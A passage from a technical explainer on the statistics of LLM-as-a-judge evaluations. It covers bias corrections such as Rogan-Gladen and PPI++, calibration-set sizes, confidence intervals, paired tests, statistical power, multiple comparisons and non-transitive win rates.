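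Correction aims to estimate the human win rate $\theta$ and uses the judge only to reduce the cost of doing so. It still needs human labels. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a judge's comparisons contain no information about how much of its preference for, say, longer responses reflects quality and how much is bias. Analysts must make assumptions to separate the two, although they can test those assumptions with a few trusted labels. Across fifteen judges, the preference for longer responses was strong in cheap models and absent in frontier ones, so each judge needs its own test.

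### How judge errors change a win rate

A judge can mistake a method's human-labelled wins for losses, or its human-labelled losses for wins. The judge's sensitivity for that method, $q_1$, is the share of these wins that it also labels as wins. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of these losses that it also labels as losses.

The judge's count of wins therefore has two parts. People prefer the method on a share $\theta$ of the prompts, and the judge recognises $q_1$ of those wins. On the remaining $1-\theta$, it wrongly reports a win at a rate of $1-q_0$. Adding the two gives

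$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad \text{where } J = q_1 + q_0 - 1$$

The quantity $J$ is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. If the judge has the same error rates on two methods, the gap between them in the judge's verdicts is $J$ times the gap in people's verdicts.

The table applies the equation to three methods:

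| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human win rate | Judged win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| Method B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 55% | 53% |
| Method C, whose style the judge favours | 0.85 | 0.75 | 50% | 55% |

Method B's five-point lead over A shrinks to three points, but the order is still right. People rate method C level with the baseline, yet the judge ranks it first. The agreement rate is 80%, $J$ is 0.6 and kappa is about 0.6 in every row, so the problem shows up only in the separate error rates.

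If $J$ is positive, the equation also limits the judged win rate to between $1-q_0$ and $q_1$. Qu and colleagues' 87% win rate on helpful-base therefore implies that GPT-4's sensitivity in that comparison was at least about 0.87, apart from sampling error.

The win rate a judge gives a method can be off by as much as the judge's rate of disagreement with human judgements, and the errors for two methods can go in opposite directions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that an agreement rate of $r$ therefore guarantees the right order only for methods whose win rates differ by more than $2(1-r)$. At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. Guaranteeing the right order for methods two points apart would require agreement above 99%.

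### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1 - \hat q_0)}{\hat J}, \qquad \text{where } \hat J = \hat q_1 + \hat q_0 - 1$$

The hats mark estimates. The judged win rate $\hat p$ comes from the large sample, and $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$ come from a calibration set of comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled.

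The correction gives $(0.53 - 0.20)/0.60 = 55\%$ for method B and $(0.55 - 0.25)/0.60 = 50\%$ for method C. Both match the human win rates because the example uses the exact error rates.

In practice, the correction magnifies every sampling error, because it divides by $J$. If $\hat p$ is one point too high, the corrected win rate is 1.7 points too high when $J$ is 0.6, and 10 points too high when $J$ is 0.1. Variance is measured in squared units, so it grows as $1/J^2$:

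$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\, q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\, q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the sampling error from the $n$ prompts that only the judge has labelled. The other two come from estimating the judge's error rates on $m_0$ losses and $m_1$ wins, as labelled by humans.

Suppose method B has 1,000 judged prompts and a calibration set of 200, and people preferred B on 110 of the 200. The 95% margin of error is ±10.6 points. Even an unlimited number of judged prompts would only reduce it to ±9.2. Reporting only the human win rate on the 200 prompts would give a margin of ±6.9.

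### Confidence intervals and calibration-set size

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this variance to construct a confidence interval, with slight adjustments for small samples. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged items, 200 calibration items, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was. The usual interval around the raw judged rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was near 75%, where this judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out.

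They also show how the interval shrinks as the calibration set grows. In their example, where the judge reports a rate of 30%, about 200 calibration items give an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is favourable because the judged rate corrects to exactly 0% with those error rates, so the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. By the same variance formula, a method with a true win rate of 50% would need about 640 calibration items for a 10-point interval, while about 385 human verdicts would give the same width without a judge.

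Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge estimate has lower variance than the same number of human labels used alone. If judging is free and unlimited, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for this to be possible. At 0.90, the corrected estimate has lower variance for true win rates between 17% and 83%.

They then estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, using comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to improve estimates of GPT-4's win rate. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the comparison as well as the judge.

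Choosing the calibration items carefully can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten items that human judges marked as wins and ten they marked as losses, estimating the error rates roughly, and then collecting more of whichever verdict adds most to the uncertainty. This works if labelled items already exist, but with new preference pairs, someone must be paid to judge each item before its human verdict is known.

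Correcting the bias doesn't necessarily improve a ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six models with human win rates from 21% to 85%, repeatedly using a random 10% of the comparisons for calibration. They counted how often the judged ranking exactly matched the human one:

| Judge | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
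| GPT-4.1, with 40% for calibration | 61% | 75% |

The correction improved the rankings from two judges whose bias had distorted the order. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, and the correction made it worse by adding noise from the small calibration set. With four times as many calibration items, the correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking too. The closest pair of models in this test was almost six points apart, so ranking training methods that differ by two or three points would be harder.

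### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels wastefully. It learns the judge's error rates from the 200 calibration prompts, but ignores the fact that people preferred the method on 110 of them. Prediction-powered inference starts from that fact. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version described here, which works for many kinds of prediction, not just judge verdicts. For a win rate, it has five steps:

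1. Draw a random sample of $n$ prompts from the test set, and have people and the judge both compare the responses.
2. Have the judge compare the responses to the other $N$ prompts.
3. Calculate the human win rate on the labelled prompts, $\bar Y$.
4. Calculate the judged win rate on the labelled prompts, $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$, and on the others, $\hat p_{\text{rest}}$.
5. Adjust the human win rate by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the two judged ones:

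$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

Suppose people prefer the method on 58% of 200 labelled prompts. The judge prefers it on 56% of the same prompts, but on only 53% of 1,000 others. The method seems to do slightly better on the labelled prompts than on the rest, so the human figure is probably a little high. The estimate falls by the full three points to 55% with $\lambda = 1$, and stays at 58% with $\lambda = 0$, where the judge's preferences are not used.

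A judge that consistently adds five points to the method's win rate adds them to both $\hat p_{\text{rest}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$, so they cancel. This is why the estimate has the right target for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the judge is. The choice of $\lambda$ affects only the variance, which is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{human verdict},\, \text{judge verdict})}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge verdict})}$$

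The covariance measures how much human and judge verdicts vary together. If the verdicts are unrelated, $\lambda^*$ is 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.5 here, and the estimate is 56.5%. Researchers estimate $\lambda^*$ from the data, so the result is essentially never worse than using human labels alone, except perhaps in small samples.

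The table compares the methods for a true win rate of 55%, the same judge, 200 labelled prompts and 1,000 others:

| Estimate | Centred on | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judged win rate | 53% | ±3.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 55% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 55% | ±10.6 points |
| PPI++ | 55% | ±5.8 points |

The raw judged rate has the narrowest margin of error, but its interval is centered on the wrong value. Of the other three estimates, PPI++ has the narrowest margin, though it is only about one point narrower than the margin from human labels alone.

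The advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that its calibration prompts can come from a different distribution than the test prompts, whereas PPI++ needs labelled and unlabelled prompts from the same distribution. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on both sets of prompts, but people preferred the method on only 25% of some old calibration prompts, against 50% of the current ones. With $\lambda = 1$, prediction-powered inference would give 40%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 50%, because it uses only the judge's error rates from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. A researcher who draws the labelled prompts at random from the test set avoids this shift.

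The judge's error rates can also depend on the responses. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long responses and then combining the corrected results, though this leaves fewer calibration items for each estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a related method that builds the judge's true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs.

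### Sharing one calibration set between methods

Comparing ten methods using 200 human-labelled responses from each requires 2,000 labels. If the judge's error rates were the same for every method, 200 labels in total would be enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the error rates differ between methods.

Suppose a researcher measures the judge's error rates on method B and reuses them for method C, whose style the judge favours. C's judged win rate of 55% becomes $(0.55 - 0.20)/0.60 = 58\%$. Its human win rate is 50%, so the correction has increased the error from five points to eight. In general, the error after correction is

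$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J}$$

where $\theta$ is the human win rate of the method that borrows the error rates. $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are its own sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and $J$ is calculated from the borrowed rates. A poor judge magnifies the mismatch.

If PPI++ also shares calibration data, it has to divide by $J$ too. When error rates are shared, the judged gap between two methods is $J$ times the human gap, so any estimator that recovers the human gap from the judged gap has to divide by $J$. Fiedler shows that PPI++ then needs $\lambda = 1/J$, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

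He simulated two models that differed in accuracy by five points, varying the judge's $J$ and the difference in $J$ between the models. When $J$ was 0.3 for the model that supplied the calibration data and 0.6 for the other, the shared Rogan-Gladen correction was more biased than the raw judged difference, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. The intervals from PPI++ with separate calibration contained it close to 95% of the time throughout, but the test favoured PPI++ because the simulated data matched its assumptions.

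Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to say whether it led to the correct one. This is a test of correctness, not preference, and the answer key provides the true accuracies. On the 717 biology questions, a random third served for calibration. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

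| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judged difference | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same total number of labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

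Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but both judges ranked Qwen higher. The shared correction then widened Qwen's false lead, with an interval far from zero. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. Favoring models from the same family doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma 4 also graded Gemma 3 much more harshly than Qwen.

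PPI++ got the sign right with the same number of labels but overestimated the lead, and with Mistral Large its interval did not contain the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals, but PPI++ still overestimated the lead. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when $J$ is this low.

A separate check on $J$ would have clearly shown the problem in biology, where the difference between the two models was far too large to be chance. It would have missed the problem on the mathematics questions, where the difference in $J$ was small enough to be chance. The two models' true accuracies on those questions were almost equal, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge, and the interval excluded zero, so failing to detect a difference in $J$ doesn't show that there is none.

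Preference judges may behave differently, but the human study behind DPO suggests that they have the same problem. Its published win rates and agreement rates imply roughly these error rates for GPT-4 with the concise prompt, if all the figures cover the same judgements:

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Human win rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
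| SFT model | 43% | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.35 |

GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate of 32%. Correcting that figure with GPT-4's error rates on DPO produces a negative win rate, which is impossible. Correcting DPO's 54% with GPT-4's error rates on the SFT model produces 84%, whereas people gave DPO 58%.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, along with the difference in $J$ and its confidence interval. This requires human labels on every model's outputs, so evaluators still have to do much of the labelling that sharing error rates across models would avoid. Once a study has shown that the error rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models, later evaluations can reuse them.

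If the only question is which of two methods, A or B, is better, comparing them directly is cheaper. People and the judge both compare A's responses with B's, and $\theta$ becomes the share of prompts on which people prefer A's response. One random set of labelled pairs then calibrates the judge on that comparison, so the calibration does not have to carry over from one method to another.

### How many human labels a judge can save

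Even when judging is free, the best correction saves only a limited share of human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ when verdicts are win or loss, the labelled prompts are a random sample, and the method uses only the verdicts. Under these conditions, a human sample combined with unlimited judge verdicts is at most as informative as a human sample $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times its size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts.

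For a method with a true win rate of 50% and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, $\rho$ equals $J$. The limits are then as follows:

| Agreement with people | Largest gain | Labels needed to match 1,000 human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.1 times | 910 |
| 75% | 1.3 times | 750 |
| 80% | 1.6 times | 640 |
| 85% | 2.0 times | 510 |
| 90% | 2.8 times | 360 |
| 95% | 5.3 times | 190 |

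GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 65% to 70% of the DPO pairs. A judge with that level of agreement reduces the number of human labels needed by at most about a sixth.

The paper's main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. Such a judge can save at most half of the labels, however many responses it grades. This is because it makes at least as many errors as the model does. If both are right 90% of the time, a response the judge marks as wrong is about as likely to be correct as incorrect.

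This condition suits tests of correctness better than win rates. In a preference test, the model's score is its win rate against the baseline. A judge with 80% agreement meets the condition for a method that wins 85% of the time, as on HH-RLHF, but not for a method that wins 50% of the time. The correlation limit applies in both cases. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

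In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, with experts' preferences as the ground truth, the gain stayed below two for all of them. Gains rose somewhat when the judge could express uncertainty instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The paper dates from 2024, and better judges can produce larger gains, but only if their verdicts correlate more strongly with people's on the task being evaluated.

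A judge can agree with people often and still save no human labels. Suppose people prefer a method on 90% of prompts, and a judge reports a win on a random 90% of all prompts. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time, and its win rate is correct. But its verdicts are unrelated to theirs, so $J$ and $\rho$ are both 0 and it saves no labels. Researchers can't rely on its win rate either, because they would need human labels to know it was correct.

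### When the human labels are noisy

All these corrections estimate the verdicts of whoever supplied the human labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, and leave other cases to future work. Workers and researchers agreed on only 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF, so anyone applying these corrections to it first has to decide what they want to estimate.

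An evaluation can estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person, shown responses to a randomly chosen prompt, prefers the method's response. Disagreement between raters is then part of the quantity being estimated, not an error. If the raters are a random sample of the relevant people, each verdict is an unbiased draw and PPI++ works without modification. Noisier human verdicts correlate less with the judge's, so the judge saves fewer human labels. With 600 human verdicts, one rater on each of 600 prompts gives a more precise win rate than three raters on each of 200, because preferences vary across prompts as well as people. A few prompts should still have several raters, to measure how much people disagree.

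The other target is the verdict people would reach after checking the facts. Ordinary labels are noisy measurements of that verdict, and calibrating a judge against them reproduces their errors. Suppose careful raters would prefer a method on 55% of prompts, and ordinary workers identify the better response 75.5% of the time. This is the accuracy estimated earlier for HH-RLHF, assuming workers and researchers are equally good. The workers would then prefer the method on 52.6% of prompts, and a judge perfectly corrected against their labels would give the same win rate.

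Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to crowdworkers as well as to language models. Crowdworkers' verdicts can therefore replace the judge's in the correction, with a smaller set of careful labels as the human standard. In the tenant's case, someone would look up the legal deadline and click the link for a random sample of prompts, and PPI++ could combine those verdicts with the crowdworkers' cheaper ones. The limit on savings still applies, so if crowdworkers are only slightly better than chance, the money is better spent on careful raters.

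Taking the majority verdict of three workers improves accuracy if their errors are independent. If each worker is right 75.5% of the time, the majority would be right 85% of the time. But if all three are misled by the same dead link, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

Noise in the labels also makes it harder to share calibration data between methods. Suppose a judge identifies the better response 90% of the time for every method, and workers do so 80% of the time, with independent errors. The judge's specificity, measured against the workers' labels, is 74% for a method that is truly better on half the prompts but only 50% for one that is better on 80% of them. Many of the second method's apparent losses are workers' mistakes, so the judge is marked wrong when it correctly calls them wins. This may explain some of the variation in GPT-4's error rates in the DPO study. A researcher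 who used error rates from one of these methods to correct the other's results would get the wrong answer, even though the judge is equally accurate on both.

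## How large a win-rate gap chance can produce

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, a win rate depends on which prompts are in the test set and which responses the model happens to write. If researchers repeat the evaluation with the same method but new prompts, the win rate changes.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the prompts in a test set as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar prompts. The win rate on the test set then estimates the win rate across that population. Someone who cares only about those 500 prompts can ignore the sampling error, but people who use an assistant will ask it other things.

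### The margin of error on one win rate

Each prompt contributes 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the true win rate is $p$, the variance of a single verdict is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the variance by $n$, and the square root gives the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% margin} = 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

The last column of the table gives the margin on the gap between two methods with win rates near 50%, each tested on its own set of $n$ prompts.

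| Prompts | Margin at 50% | Margin at 80% | Margin on a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±7.8 | ±13.9 |
| 256 | ±6.1 | ±4.9 | ±8.7 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±3.5 | ±6.2 |
| 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | ±3.5 | ±2.8 | ±4.9 |
| 2,307 (harmless-base test set) | ±2.0 | ±1.6 | ±2.9 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the judge gives a probability instead of a win or loss, so the binomial formula overstates the error, and researchers should calculate the variance from the scores.

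The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve, and it can be badly wrong when there are few prompts. If a method wins all 20 of its comparisons, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the true win rate were certainly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for the 20 wins. For a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts, the Wilson margin is also ±6.1 points, so the choice of formula matters mainly for small or lopsided samples.

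Many papers report no margin of error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover papers on training methods, but Fiedler describes reporting raw judge outputs without intervals as common practice.

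### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their intervals overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, points out that this doesn't answer the question of which method is better. The error in a gap combines the errors in both win rates, and independent errors partly cancel:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

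For two equal standard errors, the margin on the gap is therefore 1.41 times the margin on one win rate, not twice as large.

Suppose two methods win 50% and 57% of comparisons, each on its own 500 prompts. The 7-point gap has a margin of ±6.2 points, so it is statistically significant, even though the methods' confidence intervals (45.6% to 54.4% and 52.7% to 61.3%) overlap. The gap would have to be nearly 9 points for the intervals not to overlap.

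Checking whether one method's win rate lies outside the other's interval is too lenient a test. A win rate of 55% lies outside the interval around 50%, but the margin of error on the gap is ±6.2 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance.

### Pairing the methods by prompt

Methods in the same paper usually answer the same prompts, so their results aren't independent. Both methods will probably beat a garbled baseline response and lose to an excellent one. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt removes this shared variation.

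The table shows two ways in which method A could win 55% and method B 50% of comparisons with a baseline on the same 500 prompts:

| | Results tend to match | Results unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both beat the baseline | 200 | 138 |
| Only A beats it | 75 | 137 |
| Only B beats it | 50 | 112 |
| Neither beats it | 175 | 113 |
| Gap with 95% margin | 5 ± 4.4 points | 5 ± 6.2 points |

Only the prompts where the methods get different results affect the gap. If A alone wins on a share $b$ of the prompts and B alone wins on a share $c$, the gap is $b - c$ and its standard error is

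$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

When the results tend to match, $b$ is 0.15 and $c$ is 0.10, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The same two win rates therefore differ significantly in the first column but not in the second.

Choosing between the columns requires prompt-by-prompt results, which published win rates don't provide. Miller asks researchers to report paired differences and the correlation between scores. Without these, readers have to use the wider unpaired margin. Qu and colleagues' four Llama3-8B models, for example, had length-controlled win rates between 19.2% and 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2. If these are treated as ordinary win rates on 805 prompts, the unpaired margin is about ±4 points, which is wider than even the largest gap of 3.5 points, though paired results might show that the gap is real.

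McNemar's test also uses only the prompts where the methods differ. The first column has 125 of these, split 75 to 50, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 3.1% of the time. For samples of 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends a version of this test called mid-p, and an interval for the gap that the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price developed. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian paired interval, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett-Price interval performed better in the worst cases. Both papers found that intervals from the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, are usually too narrow in small samples.

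None of these tests corrects for judge error, and Arawjo warns that running them on raw judge scores can produce many false positives.

### How many prompts a small gap requires

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power with a 5% false-positive rate. The number of prompts needed to detect a gap $\delta$ is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

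where $V$ is the variance that one prompt contributes to the estimated gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

With separate prompts for each method and win rates near 50%, $V$ is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Detecting a two-point gap then takes $7.85 \times 0.5 / 0.02^2$, or about 9,800 prompts per method. The four HH-RLHF test subsets that Liu and colleagues counted have only about 8,500 pairs in total.

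Comparing the two methods head-to-head involves only one uncertain proportion, so $V$ is 0.25. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% takes about 4,900 comparisons that produce a winner. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the test needs about 6,100 prompts.

| Gap | Prompts per method, unpaired | Decided comparisons, head-to-head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 |
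| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 10 points | 390 | 200 |

A head-to-head gap here is the distance from 50%, so a two-point gap means one method wins 52% and the other 48%. Pairing two methods' results against a common baseline can reduce the sample size needed as much as head-to-head judging does. If those results match as often as in the first column of the earlier table, $V$ is again about 0.25.

Comparing two methods head-to-head has a larger advantage over comparing each with a common baseline when that baseline is weak. If the methods' win rates against the baseline are 85% and 83%, the Bradley-Terry model implies that the better method wins 53.7% of direct comparisons. Detecting the gap takes about 5,300 prompts per method when each is compared with the baseline and the results are analyzed without pairing, but only about 1,400 head-to-head comparisons, excluding ties.

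Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a three-point gap. The example mistakenly uses a paired variance of 1/9. Two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 give a paired variance of 1/12, which reduces the number of questions to about 730. Win rates need far more prompts because a win-or-loss verdict varies more than the fractional scores in his example. Detecting a three-point gap between win rates near 50% takes about 4,400 prompts per method in an unpaired comparison.

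Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose the true gap is two points and researchers test each method on its own 500 prompts. They have about a 10% chance of a significant result, and they get one only if the observed gap exceeds 6.2 points, more than three times the true gap. About one in twenty of these significant results would favour the wrong method.

### Sampled responses and repeated judge calls

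The variance of a win rate comes partly from the choice of prompts and partly from randomness on a given prompt, because the model could have written a different response and the judge might have given a different verdict. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

If a researcher samples one response per prompt, the standard error above already includes both parts. An interval based only on reruns with the same prompts leaves out the variation from the choice of prompts. A researcher who runs the same 500 prompts three times and gets win rates of 54%, 55% and 54% has learned little about how the method would do on 500 other prompts.

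Sampling several responses per prompt and averaging the results reduces only the prediction noise. If a method's chance of winning varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, prediction noise accounts for two-thirds of the variance. In that case, with 500 prompts, four responses per prompt reduce the margin from ±4.4 to ±3.1 points, and even unlimited responses can't reduce it below ±2.5. A researcher who treats the 2,000 verdicts as 2,000 independent prompts would report ±2.2, which is too narrow.

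Repeated judge calls on the same response help even less, because they average out only the judge's randomness and not the variation across responses and prompts.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to remove prediction noise. In the same example, a prompt on which the method had a 60% chance of winning might become a certain win, and one with a 40% chance a certain loss. The variance between prompts then triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The margin with one response per prompt stays the same, but sampling more responses can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the win rate itself.

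### Related prompts

The formulas assume independent prompts. If several prompts come from one source, such as successive turns of a conversation, they partly repeat the same information. For groups of $m$ prompts whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose 25 workers each wrote 20 of the 500 prompts, and a method's results on prompts by the same worker have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is then 1.95, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 256 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from ±4.4 to ±6.1 points. This is a realistic concern for HH-RLHF, where about 20 workers produced most of the data, but calculating the actual correction requires knowing who wrote each prompt.

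Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a model's score varies across repeated draws of mathematics problems built from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. But template variants are much more alike than most prompts. When Qiu grouped programming tasks by software project, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03.

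Clustered standard errors, which measure how much results vary between groups, can correct for related prompts. In Miller's tests on existing benchmarks, they were up to three times as large as ordinary standard errors. However, they need a fair number of groups. When Qiu made the same kind of correction by resampling whole templates, the confidence intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. Estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions raised this to at least 93%.

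### Training seeds and tuning

A win rate describes one trained model, but papers usually make claims about the method that produced it. Training again with the same method but a different seed gives a different model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained models on HH-RLHF prompts and found that in some settings, benchmark accuracy collapsed with certain seeds but not others.

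More prompts can't reduce the variation between training seeds. If a method's win rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the gap between two methods is at least ±5.5 points with one training run per method, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs per method would lower that minimum to about ±2.5 points.

Using test results to pick hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, exaggerates win rates, just as using them to pick the temperature does. If ten settings are equally good and each is tested on 500 prompts with independent errors, the highest measured win rate will be about 3.4 points too high on average. Testing the settings on the same prompts makes their errors correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers the exaggeration to about 2.4 points.

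*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin et al., 2024) criticises the common practice of comparing the best version of a new method with a baseline at fixed settings. Even when researchers tune both methods, they may try more settings for one than for the other. Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO and 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO, with the same range of learning rates and training lengths for both. If 5 and 24 were the total numbers of settings and all were equally good, comparing each method's best score would put the method with 24 ahead by about 1.2 points on average, given 500 shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5. Choosing settings on separate prompts and scoring only the chosen model on the test set removes this bias.

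### Testing many methods

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. With 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) makes 19 comparisons with DPO on grade-school mathematics and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to keep the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. The corrected threshold is $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. Two methods, ORPO and DPOP, had p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, which are below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected one.

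The stricter threshold costs power. Detecting a two-point gap head-to-head now takes about 9,300 decided comparisons instead of 4,900.

Tests that share prompts, or that all compare a method with the same DPO model, aren't independent, so the true chance of at least one false positive is usually below 62%, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. For samples of at least 30, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which estimates from the data how strongly the tests are related. Any correction has to count every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper.

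### When the baseline gives the wrong winner

Unlimited prompts would remove the random error from win rates against a common baseline, but not the problem of non-transitive preferences. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, and an ideal judge grades every response from 0 to 10:

| Prompts | Baseline | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
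| Recipes | 7 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Programming | 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Win rate against the baseline | – | 67% | 33% | 33% |

Method A leads by 33 points in win rate against the baseline, but C beats A on recipes and programming and so wins 67% of their direct comparisons. A beats B by the same margin, and B beats C, so no ranking is consistent with all three results. All three methods have an average grade of 6. A leads because the baseline happens to be weakest on programming, where A is mediocre.

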